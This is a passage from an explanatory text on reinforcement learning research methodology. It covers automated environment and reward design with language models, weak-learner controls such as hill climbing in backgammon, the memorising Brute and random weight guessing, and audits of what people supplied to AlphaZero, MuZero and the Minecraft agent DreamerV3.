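Interactions also make it harder to improve a design. Park and colleagues simulated a designer who improves one part of an environment at a time. At each step, the designer could choose the human experts' version of the observations, actions, reward or another part. In all three robot tasks, this search could get stuck at a design that no single change would improve, although changing two to four parts together would.

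They also asked Eureka, the program that uses GPT-4 to write rewards, to design other parts of the four-legged robot's environment. The human design scored 0.973. Eureka did about as well when it designed only the reward (0.986), only the observations (0.967) or only the actions (0.982). When it had to design the reward and the observations together, its best score was 0.196. When it had to design all three, GPT-4 failed to produce working code. An automated designer that matches human experts on one part may therefore depend on human choices in all the others.

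*A General Approach of Automated Environment Design* (Wolgast and Nieße, 2025) used a more conventional search to vary several parts of the environment at once, treating the design choices as hyperparameters. The agents had to control a power grid at low cost without overloading it. The search varied 15 choices about the training data, observations, reward and actions. For each of five grid tasks, it tried 100 designs with three training runs each. The best designs matched or beat one that the researchers had designed by hand in an earlier study.

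Only two to five of the 15 choices had a statistically significant effect, depending on the measure of success. The others may have had effects too small for the experiment to detect. In follow-up tests with longer training, the new designs still beat the manual one when the learning algorithm stayed the same. With a different algorithm, the advantage was less consistent, which suggests that the search had partly fitted the environments to one algorithm. Wolgast and Nieße had also narrowed the search beforehand. They set some of its ranges by educated guesses and fixed episodes at one step after early tests showed that longer episodes did much worse.

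Researchers have made progress in using newer language models to design several parts together. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra, 2026) presents LIMEN, which uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write code for both the observations and the reward. LIMEN trains agents with each design, keeps a varied set of the better ones and prompts the model to improve them. After 30 designs, the researchers retrained the best with ten new seeds.

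On the two harder of three grid puzzles, agents succeeded in 99% and 85% of attempts when LIMEN designed both the observations and the reward, but in only 19% and 1% when it designed the reward alone. A robot arm that had to follow a moving point never succeeded when LIMEN designed only the observations. It succeeded in 70% of attempts when LIMEN designed only the reward, and in 45% when LIMEN designed both. Joint design was therefore not always best, but it was the only approach that never failed badly. The most important component also differed between tasks, because the puzzles needed better observations and the arm needed a better reward.

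In five repetitions of LIMEN's search on the hardest puzzle, two found designs with success rates of 76% and 69%, and the other three stayed below 10%. The main results come from the best of the five. Many of the designs LIMEN found resemble those of human engineers, with relative positions as observations and potential-based bonuses for progress. The prompt had told the language model to normalise the observations and reward progress towards the goal. As with Eureka, people also supplied the measure of success and a description of the environment. *Agent^2* (2025) describes a related system that also redesigns the actions, but it too starts from an environment that people built.

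Computing time limits all these methods, because testing one design requires training at least one agent. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) reports that the average reward written by a language model fails, so finding a good one takes many attempts. The same paper describes a program that derives its own measures of success from a written description of the task, so people no longer supply those measures but still supply the description. Li, Tan and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Scripted Search*, note that a full search for a reward can take hundreds of hours. They kept everything except the reward as people had designed it, gave a language model agent the complete record of earlier attempts, and let it decide what to try next. With the same number of attempts, its rewards led to a success rate on ten manipulation tasks 29.9% higher than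 the average of five earlier search methods.

In *From Trainee to Trainer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a small language model helped to design its own training. It learned to plan paths for several figures on a grid with holes. After each round of training, it received a summary of its failures and chose the mix of puzzles for the next round. After training only on puzzles with two figures, it found valid paths for 51.7% of new puzzles with three, compared with 40.4% for the same model trained on a fixed, randomly chosen mix. For each of eight grid sizes, the model chose only three numbers: how many puzzles to generate, how many holes to include and how often a figure must wait for another. Chen and colleagues wrote the puzzle generator, the reward and a set of guidelines for choosing the numbers.

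## Testing with weak learners in the same environment

Researchers can keep the design around a learner and replace the learner itself with a much weaker one. This is the reverse of an ablation, which keeps the learner and changes part of the design. If the weak learner does nearly as well, much of the success comes from the environment and the way people connected the program to it, rather than from the original learning method.

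Such a result affects what readers can infer about the original learner from its success, but it doesn't refute a claim of learning from scratch. A program can learn an easy task from scratch, and the weak learner has often done so.

### TD-Gammon

In backgammon, two players roll dice and race their pieces in opposite directions along a track. A player can land on a lone enemy piece to send it back, or build a barrier to hold up the opponent. In *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, Tesauro (1992) trained a neural network to estimate the chance of winning from any position. The program played both sides, and for each roll it generated all the legal moves and chose the one leading to the position the network rated best.

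The network learned by comparing each estimate with the next one. If $Y_t$ is the estimate at step $t$, the program changes the weights $w$ by

$$w_{t+1} - w_t = \alpha\,(Y_{t+1} - Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $\nabla_w Y_k$ is the change in the weights that most quickly raises the estimate for position $k$. If a position turns out better than expected, the program raises its estimate and, to a lesser degree, the estimates for the positions that led to it. Tesauro set $\lambda$ to 0.7 after some tuning, so the position three steps before the latest one counts 0.7³, or about 34%, as much. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces $Y_{t+1}$.

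In the first experiments, the network's input was only the number of each player's pieces at each location. Tesauro wrote that this network could "learn from scratch". Before training, such networks won about 1% of their games against Gammontool, a typical commercial program. After 200,000 games of self-play, the best one won 66.2%. A network with the same input, trained on a large collection of expert decisions, won 59.4%.

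Tesauro then added hand-crafted features, such as the strength of a blockade and the likelihood of a piece being hit. They came from Neurogammon, his earlier program, which had learned from expert games. The best network with these features won 73% of its games against Gammontool, and networks of this kind became TD-Gammon. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) reports that version 2.1 lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point over 40 games. By then the program also searched ahead and used a formula from the 1970s to decide when to double the stakes.

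Tesauro calls only the raw-board experiments "completely knowledge-free". The claim that TD-Gammon reached master level without human knowledge combines the input of the raw-board network with the playing strength of the second network.

### The hill-climbing experiment

Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, suspected that backgammon itself explained much of this success. They started with a champion network much like Tesauro's, with 20 hidden units and 3,980 weights, all set to zero. In each generation, their program made a challenger by adding small random changes to the champion's weights, and the two played a few games. If the challenger won enough of them, the program moved the champion's weights 5% of the way towards the challenger's. This method, a form of *hill climbing*, does not identify which moves won a game.

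After 100,000 generations, the champion won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences. Pollack and Blair's best players won about 45%. The two researchers believed these players were nearly as strong as Tesauro's raw-board network, although nobody had tested that network against Pubeval.

The weak learner also had some human help. Pollack and Blair watched the first run and decided when to make the contests stricter. At first a challenger needed three wins out of four, then five out of six after 10,000 generations and seven out of eight after 70,000. When they repeated the experiment ten times with this schedule, only one run produced a competitive player. They then let the program make the contests stricter whenever more than 15% of challengers succeeded, and all ten new runs worked, though none quite matched the original player.

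Their explanation for the success begins with how a backgammon game unfolds. They took positions from the champion's games against itself and played each one out with 200 different sequences of dice. As long as the two sides' pieces could still meet, the chance of winning typically stayed between about 15% and 85%. Almost every move could therefore still affect the result, and the program could learn from it. In many other games, an early blunder can decide the outcome, so a learner gains very little from the moves that follow.

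The dice also keep a self-playing program from repeating the same narrow kind of game. Backgammon has no draws, and even random play eventually produces a winner. Self-play adds an opponent of suitable strength at every stage. When Pollack and Blair instead trained players against a fixed opponent, trying a weak, a medium and a strong one in turn, all the players ended up worse than those trained by self-play with the same procedure.

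### Tesauro's reply

*Why did TD-Gammon Work?*, an earlier version of the paper, called Tesauro's learning method "non-essential" to the program's success. In 1998, Pollack and Blair wrote that the method gave some advantage but was not essential.

In *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, Tesauro (1998) answered by testing his 1992 networks against Pubeval over 10,000 games each. The network with 20 hidden units, the same number as in the hill-climbing experiment, won 55.7%, and the one with 40 won 60.2%. Tesauro estimated that each percentage point against Pubeval is worth about 35 points in the rating system for human tournaments. By that estimate, the gap between 40–45% and 56% is roughly 400 to 550 rating points, about the difference between an average player and a world-class one.

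Tesauro also suspected that the gap arose because hill climbing had found a good linear strategy and then got stuck. Pubeval uses linear functions of the board, which give each arrangement of pieces on a point a fixed value wherever the other pieces are. Good play requires that value to change, since holding the seventh point, for example, is useful early in the game but a liability once the other pieces are home. When Tesauro repeated the hill-climbing experiment, the network reached 41%, and its weights were still very small when it stopped improving. A network with such small weights behaves almost like a linear function.

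The reply refutes the claim of near parity, and with it the idea that the learning method hardly mattered, but not the argument about backgammon. Hill climbing took a network from no wins to about 40% against a decent program, using only the results of a few games at a time. Tesauro himself had written in 1995 that the dice helped learning, and that his networks first learned a linear strategy that was already better than typical beginners' play. Backgammon made the early progress easy, though Tesauro's method was needed to go further.

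Experience with other games at the time supports this reading. Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver describe "lingering disappointment" that several attempts to repeat the success in Othello, Go and chess had failed. AlphaZero later mastered chess through self-play, but with a powerful search and randomness added by its designers.

### The Brute and sticky actions

A weak learner can also test whether an agent responds to what it sees. The Atari 2600 had no source of randomness, so in the original test suite the same sequence of actions always produced the same game. An agent could get a high score by memorising a good sequence. Machado and colleagues showed this with a program called the Brute.

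The Brute builds a tree of everything it has tried. Each branch is one complete history of play, and the program records the rewards that followed. It replays the best sequence of actions found so far and occasionally inserts a random action to look for a better sequence. It does not interpret the picture and can't apply what it learned in one situation to a similar one. In an earlier comparison under different test conditions, the Brute had beaten the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

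Machado and colleagues then introduced *sticky actions*. On every frame, the emulator has a 0.25 probability of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. A new action starts a third of a frame late on average, which hardly affects an agent that watches the screen. But if a memorised sequence changes action 100 times, the probability that every change takes effect on time is 0.75¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3 trillion.

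The table shows average scores after 50 million frames, from 24 runs of the Brute and five of DQN.

| Game | Brute, no randomness | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no randomness | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |

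Without randomness, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders, so a high score in those games was no evidence that an agent was using the screen. With sticky actions, the Brute lost most of its score in every game, while DQN lost at most 11%. DQN's play must have depended on the screen, so the experiment supports DQN despite its lower scores in those two games without randomness.

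Freeway was too hard for the Brute from the start. The player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores a point for each crossing. The Brute probably did badly because it can't generalise and has to discover each crossing separately.

Random starting points are a weaker safeguard. DQN's 0 to 30 idle frames allow at most 31 beginnings, and the game is still predictable after that. Machado and colleagues report that programs like the Brute still do well with these random starts. They also considered replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones, but a single wrong move in Q\*bert can throw the player off the pyramid. With sticky actions, an agent can prepare for a possible repeat by releasing the joystick before it reaches the edge.

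### Guessing the weights

The weakest baseline is a network with random weights and no training. In *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020) tested small networks of this kind on five standard control tasks. For each of three network designs, they generated 10,000 networks and ran each one for 20 episodes.

In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. More than 3% of the simplest networks, which had only eight weights, solved the task. If 3% of guesses succeed, a person needs about 33 guesses on average, and 100 guesses succeed at least once with a probability of

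$$1 - (1 - 0.03)^{100} \approx 0.95$$

An algorithm that solves CartPole after hundreds of training episodes has therefore shown very little. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), which introduced TRPO, had already noted that a linear policy with six parameters is easy to optimise for this task.

The other four tasks were harder to solve by guessing. The table gives the best average score among the 30,000 networks, next to a threshold that Oller and colleagues derived from public leaderboards.

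| Task | Threshold for success | Best guessed network |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 195 | 200 |
| Mountain Car, continuous control | 90 | 96.1 |
| Mountain Car | −110 | −120.2 |
| Acrobot | −60 | −75.6 |
| Pendulum | −140 | −635.3 |

Guessing did not come close to solving Pendulum, so an algorithm that solves it has done better than guessing. In the continuous version of Mountain Car, where a car with a weak engine has to rock its way up a hill, whether guessing succeeded depended on the form of the network. The networks in the table had no bias terms, the constant inputs that most networks include. When Oller and colleagues added them, the best score fell from 96.1 to 74.2, below the threshold. A program's score can therefore depend on its designers' choices even when the program learns nothing.

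### Linear policies for simulated walkers

The TRPO paper reported that its simulated bodies learned to swim, hop and walk "using minimal prior knowledge". Its policies were neural networks, and many readers assumed that such complex movements required them. *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues, 2017) tested this assumption with linear policies, in which the torque at each joint is a weighted sum of the observations plus a constant. It also tested policies that pass the observations through a layer of fixed random weights and train only the layer after it.

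The control was weak only in the form of its policy. Its learning algorithm was standard and fairly powerful, similar to TRPO. The neural network scores below are published TRPO results.

| Body | Linear policy | Policy with random features | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 366 | 365 | 131 |
| Hopper | 3,651 | 3,810 | 3,668 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,149 | 6,620 | 4,800 |
| Walker | 5,234 | 5,867 | 5,594 |
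| Ant | 4,607 | 4,816 | 5,007 |
| Humanoid | 6,440 | 6,849 | 6,482 |

The linear policy beat the neural network on Swimmer, practically matched it on Hopper and Humanoid, and scored within 14% of it on the rest. It sometimes learned more slowly. On Walker, it needed 36,840 episodes to reach a good score, while the network needed 14,250.

Part of the explanation is that the environment supplies the angle and speed of each joint as separate numbers, so the policy has no images to interpret. Rajeswaran and colleagues also point to the standard starting poses and termination rules, which let a policy score highly even if it works only near one repeated movement. A push knocked the trained walker over, and it could not get up.

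The researchers then made the tasks harder. They started some episodes with the walker on the ground, removed the termination rules and adjusted the rewards accordingly. The linear policy learned to get up and move forward, but its gait was less efficient than the neural network's. A policy with 500 random features did better than both. The harder task showed a difference between simple and richer policies that was barely visible on the standard one, but it still gave no clear reason to prefer a deep network.

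Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, simplified the learning algorithm as well. Their method searches for a good linear policy by randomly changing its weights. On the standard walking tasks, it needed no more experience than the best existing methods and at least 15 times less computation than the fastest of them. Because it took so little computation, they could run it with hundreds of random seeds, and performance varied widely between seeds. In the published version, *Simple random search of static linear policies is competitive for reinforcement learning*, they warn that the usual way of evaluating such methods, including their own, makes them look better than they are.

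Despite its name, this random search learns by using the results of earlier trials to improve the policy. Oller and colleagues stress that this differs from their own method, in which every guess is independent of the earlier ones. The success of the random search shows that walking in these simulators doesn't require a sophisticated algorithm or a deep network, but not that a person could find a walking policy by guessing.

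### Atari with six neurons

In *Playing Atari with Six Neurons*, Cuccu, Togelius and Cudré-Mauroux (2019) trained agents whose decision network had one neuron for each available action, between six and 18 depending on the game. The networks they used for comparison had at least 650 neurons.

A separate program processes the images. It starts with an empty dictionary and adds whatever parts of a screen the existing entries can't reproduce. In Q\*bert, the first entry was the background, and later ones showed lit cubes, the player's figure and an enemy. The program describes each new screen as a list of ones and zeros marking which entries are present. The tiny network receives only this list, and an evolutionary method adjusts its weights between episodes.

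The title counts only the neurons that make the decisions. Cuccu and colleagues are open about this, since they aimed to separate seeing from deciding. They argue that the image program is too simple to contribute to the decisions, so the decisions must be fairly simple.

Their scores support this only in part. They compared their agents with larger networks that other researchers had trained by evolution, not with DQN. Over ten games, the small networks beat both of the main comparison methods in three, scored between them in two and did worse than both in five. They scored 1,250 in Q\*bert, against 695 and 147.5 for the comparison methods, and 325 in Demon Attack, against 3,590 and 1,166.5. Each game lasted at most 1,000 frames, or about 17 seconds, which lowered the scores in most games. The results show that a few neurons can play some Atari games reasonably well once another program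 has described the screen. Describing the screen is much of the task, as it was with Liang and colleagues' hand-written features.

### Choosing a control and reading its result

Pollack and Blair recommend that once people have refined an environment to suit a learning method, it should be "benchmarked against the weakest possible algorithm". A useful control lacks the ability that the claim is about but is otherwise as similar as possible to the system being tested. A memoriser can test the claim that an agent reacts to the screen, and a linear policy can test the claim that a task needs a deep network. For a language model, researchers can assign rewards at random, which removes the information in the reward but leaves the rest of the training unchanged.

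The control should receive the same observations, actions and rewards as the original agent and take the same test. Pollack and Blair had to guess how their player compared with Tesauro's because the two had met different opponents, and they guessed wrong. The amount of practice also matters. Random guessing would eventually solve almost any task, so success after 30 guesses is much stronger evidence that a task is easy than success after 30 billion.

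If the control succeeds, the task doesn't require the ability the control lacks, but the original agent may have used that ability anyway. DQN reacted to the screen in Asterix, although a program could score higher without doing so. A tester can check this by changing the task so that the ability becomes necessary, as Machado and colleagues did with sticky actions. A successful control also doesn't show whether the environment or the interface made the task easy. A linear policy that walks well when it receives joint angles might fail with camera images of the same body, and only a test with both inputs would show how much the choice of observations contributed.

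A failed control is harder to interpret than a successful one, because it may only need better settings. Hill climbing could learn backgammon, but nine of Pollack and Blair's first ten repetitions failed. A tester who had run only one of those nine would probably have concluded that backgammon was too hard for such a simple method.

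## Two complete audits: AlphaZero and the Minecraft diamond agent

Ablations and weak learners each test one part of a system. To judge a whole claim, a reader also needs a list of everything people supplied, marked to show which items have been tested. AlphaZero and DreamerV3, an agent that found diamonds in the video game Minecraft, suit such an audit because their designers made bold claims and documented their systems well. AlphaZero's designers built most of the human help into the program, while DreamerV3's built most of it into the game.

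### How AlphaZero learns from its own games

AlphaZero combines a neural network with *Monte Carlo tree search*. Given a position, the network returns a probability for each move and an estimate $v$ of the result, where 1 is a win and −1 a loss. The search uses these numbers to explore possible continuations.

The search works in rounds called simulations. In each one, the program starts from the current position, picks a move, uses the rules to compute the next position, picks a reply, and continues until it reaches a position that is not yet in its search tree. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds the evaluation to the running average for every move along the path. If that position ends the game, the program uses the true result instead.

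Within the tree, the program picks the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)}$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the average evaluation of the move so far, $P(a)$ is the network's probability for it, $n(a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $N$ is the total number of tries for all moves. The constant $c$ is about 1.25. Suppose that after 100 simulations the search has tried one move 80 times, with an average of 0.60 and a probability of 0.6, and another only 4 times, with an average of 0.55 and a probability of 0.1. The first move scores 0.60 + 0.09 = 0.69 and the second 0.55 + 0.25 = 0.80, so the next simulation explores the second.

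During training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations before each move and then picks a move in proportion to how often the search tried it. If three moves received 600, 150 and 50 tries, their probabilities $\pi$ are 75%, 19% and 6%. The program plays both sides until the game ends with a result $z$, and then adjusts the network to reduce

$$(z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a)$$

plus a small penalty for large weights. The first term moves the network's estimate towards the actual result. The second moves its probabilities $p$ towards those of the search. If the network gave the best move 40% and the search arrived at 75%, training raises the 40%. The next search then starts from better probabilities and spends more of its simulations on good moves.

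At the start of training, the network's weights are random, so its evaluations are useless. The only reliable information comes from finished games, because the rules determine their results.

Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game. The chess version played 44 million games in nine hours, on 5,000 of Google's specialised processors. It then played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing 72, although it examined 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. The shogi version won 90 games against the program Elmo, drew two and lost eight.

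### AlphaZero's parts list

Silver and colleagues disclose five kinds of domain knowledge: the grid layout of the network's inputs and outputs, the use of the rules inside the search, the use of the rules to encode positions and moves, the typical number of legal moves, and a limit on game length. They do not count the tree search, which they describe as general-purpose, but a full audit has to include it.

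| Item supplied | Role | Tested? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rules as a simulator inside the search | Guidance | Yes, in MuZero | A learned model did as well |
| Removal of illegal moves | Specification in real play, guidance inside the search | Partly, in MuZero | The search managed without it |
| Tree search with 800 simulations per move | Guidance | Only in related programs | Large losses without it |
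| Castling rights, repetitions and moves without progress as inputs | Specification | Not separately | |
| The last eight positions as inputs | Mostly guidance | Not separately | |
| Moves encoded on the board's grid | Guidance | Yes, in chess and shogi | A plain list did almost as well |
| Convolutional network | Guidance | No | |
| Final score of 1, 0 or −1 | Specification | Not applicable | |
| Very long chess and shogi games scored as draws | Specification, slightly altered | No | |
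| Exploration noise scaled to the game | Guidance | No | |
| Other search and training settings | Guidance | Reused in three games | Strong play in all three |

For chess, the network's input is 119 planes, each an 8-by-8 grid. Fourteen planes describe each of the last eight positions, with one for each of the six piece types on each side and two for repetitions. The other seven give the player's colour, the move count, each side's castling rights and the number of moves without progress. Some of this information is part of the task, since the board alone doesn't show whether the king may still castle or whether a draw is near. Silver and colleagues write that training worked with many reasonable ways of encoding positions and moves, but they give no figures.

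AlphaZero's output for chess covers 4,672 conceivable moves. Each square has 56 moves in a straight line, eight knight moves and nine ways to promote a pawn to something other than a queen. People designed this scheme from the rules of chess. When the designers replaced it with a plain list of moves, training was slightly slower but the final result was almost identical, so the scheme mattered little.

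The noise keeps self-play from repeating the same games. Before each search, the program mixes random numbers into the network's move probabilities for the current position. A parameter controls how widely the noise spreads over the moves, and the designers set it to 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go, using lower values for games with more legal moves.

The rules define the game, but AlphaZero also uses them as a perfect simulator when it searches for a move. It would not need the simulator if it could learn the consequences of its moves from play, and MuZero is a test of whether that is possible.

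### What each successor lost

| | AlphaGo (2016) | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert games | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hand-made Go features | Yes | No | No | No |
| Symmetries of the Go board | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Rules inside the search | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Legal moves in the current position | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Built-in tree search | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

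AlphaGo Zero used the symmetries of Go in both training and play. During play, it rotated or reflected the board at random before the network evaluated a position. Each new network also had to win at least 55% of its games against the best earlier network before it could generate further training games. AlphaZero used neither the symmetries nor this test, and continually updated a single network instead. Its network predicted the expected result rather than the chance of winning, because chess and shogi allow draws.

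*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) then introduced MuZero, which removed the rules from the search. AlphaZero had used them to compute the next position, rule out illegal moves and recognise the end of a game. MuZero uses a learned model for all three. One part of its network turns the board into a list of numbers with no assigned meaning. A second part takes these numbers and a possible move, and predicts the numbers for the next situation. A third part uses the numbers to estimate the move probabilities and the result. Training compares these predictions with what happened over the next five moves of real games.

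MuZero's search can include illegal moves, but the network soon learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur. The search can also continue past checkmate, where the network learns to keep predicting the same result.

AlphaZero's perfect simulator could be replaced with a learned model. MuZero, which used one, matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, with a somewhat smaller network. In Go, the learned model remained as good as the real rules even when the search ran for ten seconds per move, about 100 times as long as in training.

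The abstract's claim that MuZero works "without any knowledge of the game rules" is accurate for the search but too strong for the whole system. MuZero received the list of legal moves in the current position, along with hand-written encodings of boards and moves. For chess, the move encoding included the starting square, the target square and the type of promotion.

One change brought human knowledge back in another form. The designers extended the chess input from the last eight positions to the last 100 so that the network could predict draws correctly. A chess game can end in a draw after 50 moves by each side without progress, or 100 positions. The designers didn't give the search this rule, but they used their knowledge of it to choose an input from which the network could learn it.

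### Marcus's objection

The tree search remained after all these removals, and it is the main target of Marcus's critique in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), written before MuZero. Marcus treats an agent's ability as the result of its experience and its built-in algorithms, representations and knowledge. He defines a true blank slate as having no built-in representations or knowledge and only a minimal algorithm, such as a rule for adjusting weights after a reward.

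AlphaGo Zero did not start from scratch. Its programmers built in the tree search, the rules, the board, the convolutional layers and the symmetries of Go. Marcus also points out that most of the paper's authors knew Go well, and that one of them, Fan Hui, had been European champion. He adds that the team's decision to leave out the symmetries for chess also came from human knowledge.

He compares the program with DeepMind's Atari agent, which had no rules, game-specific representation, use of symmetries or tree search. By his count, the Atari agent was closer to a blank slate. He doubts that it could have mastered Go and infers that AlphaGo Zero owed part of its strength to the additional structure. He also suspects that DeepMind had tried the Atari agent on Go and not reported the failure, though he offers no direct evidence.

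Marcus also argues that the built-in parts are narrower than anything people are born with. A person can learn a new game from its rules or play Go on a board of a different size, whereas AlphaGo Zero could play only Go, and only on one size of board.

His main factual point about the search is well supported. According to the AlphaGo Zero paper, the trained network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played without searching, 2,130 points below the full program. That gap understates the role of the search, because the network had learned from the search's choices. For the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's search-based training with the kind of learning that DQN uses, keeping the network size and the amount of training the same. The agent learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. This result also supports his point, though it comes from only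 one game, which is not a board game.

### The case for removing knowledge

Defenders can reply that the programs did not get weaker as their designers took out knowledge of Go. AlphaZero, which didn't use the symmetries, won 60 of 100 games against the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes AlphaZero as the first program to show that a method can be both general and strong.

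The match suggests that AlphaZero could do without the symmetries, but not that removing them made it stronger. Two equally strong players would produce a result at least as lopsided about 6% of the time. AlphaZero had also played 21 million training games, compared with 4.9 million for its opponent, and AlphaZero's designers note that they trained the final AlphaGo Zero for much longer than the version in the match.

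AlphaZero's success in chess and shogi is better evidence. Silver and colleagues explain that their network design suited Go, where the rules are the same everywhere on the board and depend on neighbouring points. The design fits chess less well, because pawns move only forwards, castling differs between the two sides of the board, and a queen can cross the whole board in one move. AlphaZero still beat the best specialised programs with the same design and nearly the same settings. The search alone doesn't explain this, since earlier chess programs that used Monte Carlo tree search were much weaker than conventional ones.

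Richard Sutton made the general case in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued from the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision that building human knowledge into programs helps at first, but that methods able to use ever more computing power eventually do better. He named two such methods, search and learning. By this standard, tree search is what people should build in, because it encodes no knowledge of good chess and improves with more computation. AlphaZero fits this pattern, since its strength grew faster with thinking time than Stockfish's did.

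Much of the dispute is therefore about words. Neither side denies that people wrote the search and supplied the rules. Silver and colleagues use *tabula rasa* for a program that starts without knowledge of how to play well, and they treat the search as part of the learning method. Marcus applies the phrase to the entire program. No system could meet his definition, so it cannot distinguish one system from another. He partly acknowledges this drawback, since he cites proofs that no learner can work without built-in assumptions. His objection to the title "without Human Knowledge" is stronger, because the program uses rules that people supplied.

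The factual disagreement is about how far this approach extends. Marcus thought a system that played both Atari and board games would probably need more built-in machinery than either existing program. MuZero appeared the following year and played both. It needed fewer facts about the games, which counts against Marcus's prediction, but it kept the tree search and added a learned model, which partly supports the prediction. Its designers also changed several settings for Atari, including the number of simulations and the discount factor.

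MuZero's median score across 57 Atari games was about 20 times that of a human tester, yet it scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare. Marcus had warned that success in one class of problems doesn't show that the same machinery will be enough for others. He also argues that less built-in structure is not always better. A young ibex on a cliff, for example, is safer if it doesn't have to learn to walk by trial and error.

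It is fair to say that AlphaZero learned to play chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level through self-play, without human games or hand-written advice on good play, but it was given the exact rules, a general tree search and a network laid out like the board.

### What DreamerV3's designers claimed

Minecraft creates a new three-dimensional world for each episode. To get a diamond, a player normally has to cut wood, make a series of tools, mine stone and iron, smelt the iron in a furnace and dig deep underground. An experienced player needs about 20 minutes.

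*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, published in *Nature*, presents DreamerV3 as the first algorithm, to its designers' knowledge, to collect diamonds in Minecraft "from scratch without human data or curricula". (A curriculum is a planned sequence of easier tasks.) DreamerV3 learns a *world model*, a network that predicts what will follow each action. It then trains its policy on imagined sequences about 15 steps long, and a second network estimates the rewards that would come after those steps.

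The abstract doesn't mention that the game was modified, but the main text does. An earlier version of the paper, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), gives more detail. The researchers built their environment on MineRL, the software for a series of Minecraft competitions.

| Item supplied | Role | Tested? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point for each of 12 milestones | Guidance | No | |
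| 0.01 points for each heart of health lost or regained | Guidance | No | |
| Crafting, smelting and equipping as single actions | Guidance | No | |
| A list of 25 actions chosen for this task | Guidance | No | |
| Faster block breaking | Guidance that alters the task | No | |
| Jump key held down automatically | Guidance | No | |
| Inventory, health and hunger as numbers | Guidance | No | |
| Highest count of each item so far | Guidance | No | |
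| Episodes of up to 30 minutes, ending at death | Specification | No | |
| General settings of the algorithm | Guidance | Reused on over 150 tasks | Strong results without retuning |
| The learning algorithm itself | Part of the claim | Yes, against three others | Only DreamerV3 found diamonds |

### The milestones and the faster digging

In each episode, the agent earned 1 point the first time it obtained each of 12 items. These were three pickaxes (made of wood, stone and iron), the eight materials and pieces of equipment needed to make them (logs, planks, sticks, cobblestone, iron ore, iron ingots, a crafting table and a furnace) and the diamond itself. The competition's organisers chose these milestones. The rewards hardly change how a perfect player would act, because almost every route to a diamond passes through the milestones. But they identify the steps along that route, so they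 are solution guidance if the task is to find a diamond.

The discount factor shows how much the agent probably depended on them. DreamerV3 made 20 decisions a second with a discount factor of 0.997, which gives a horizon of 333 steps, or about 17 seconds. A diamond 20 minutes away is 24,000 steps away, and its value now would be

$$0.997^{24000} \approx 5 \times 10^{-32}$$

With 12 milestones spread evenly over the same period, the next one is at most 2,000 steps away and worth at least 0.25% of a point. That is still small, but an agent can learn from it. Nobody has published a run of DreamerV3 with a reward for the diamond alone, so the effect of the milestones remains unmeasured.

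The designers' term "sparse rewards" is still fair, since an episode of up to 36,000 steps contains at most 12 milestone rewards. The agent also had to discover that it needs several logs and planks to make the later tools. The milestones are not a curriculum in the usual sense, because the task stayed the same throughout training.

In the ordinary game, a player breaks a block by holding a button, sometimes for hundreds of steps, and loses all progress by letting go. DreamerV3 chooses a random action 1% of the time by design, and 24 of the 25 actions interrupt the digging. Even if its policy otherwise always chose to dig, the probability of digging for 200 steps without a break would be

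$$(1 - 0.01 \times 24/25)^{200} \approx 0.15$$

An untrained agent would practically never manage it. The designers therefore made blocks break up to 100 times faster, so that 200 steps became two. An earlier team had also sped up digging. The designers argue that the change leaves the essential challenges of Minecraft intact, which is reasonable for exploring and planning, since the agent must still do both. But faster digging also lets any player search much more rock in 30 minutes, so the agent's results are not directly comparable with those of people playing the normal game.

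Hafner and colleagues made other fixes after having people play in the environment. The original software ended the episode as soon as the diamond ore broke, often before the player had picked up the diamond, so they removed that rule. Jumping required holding the key for more than one step, so their code kept it pressed for a fifth of a second.

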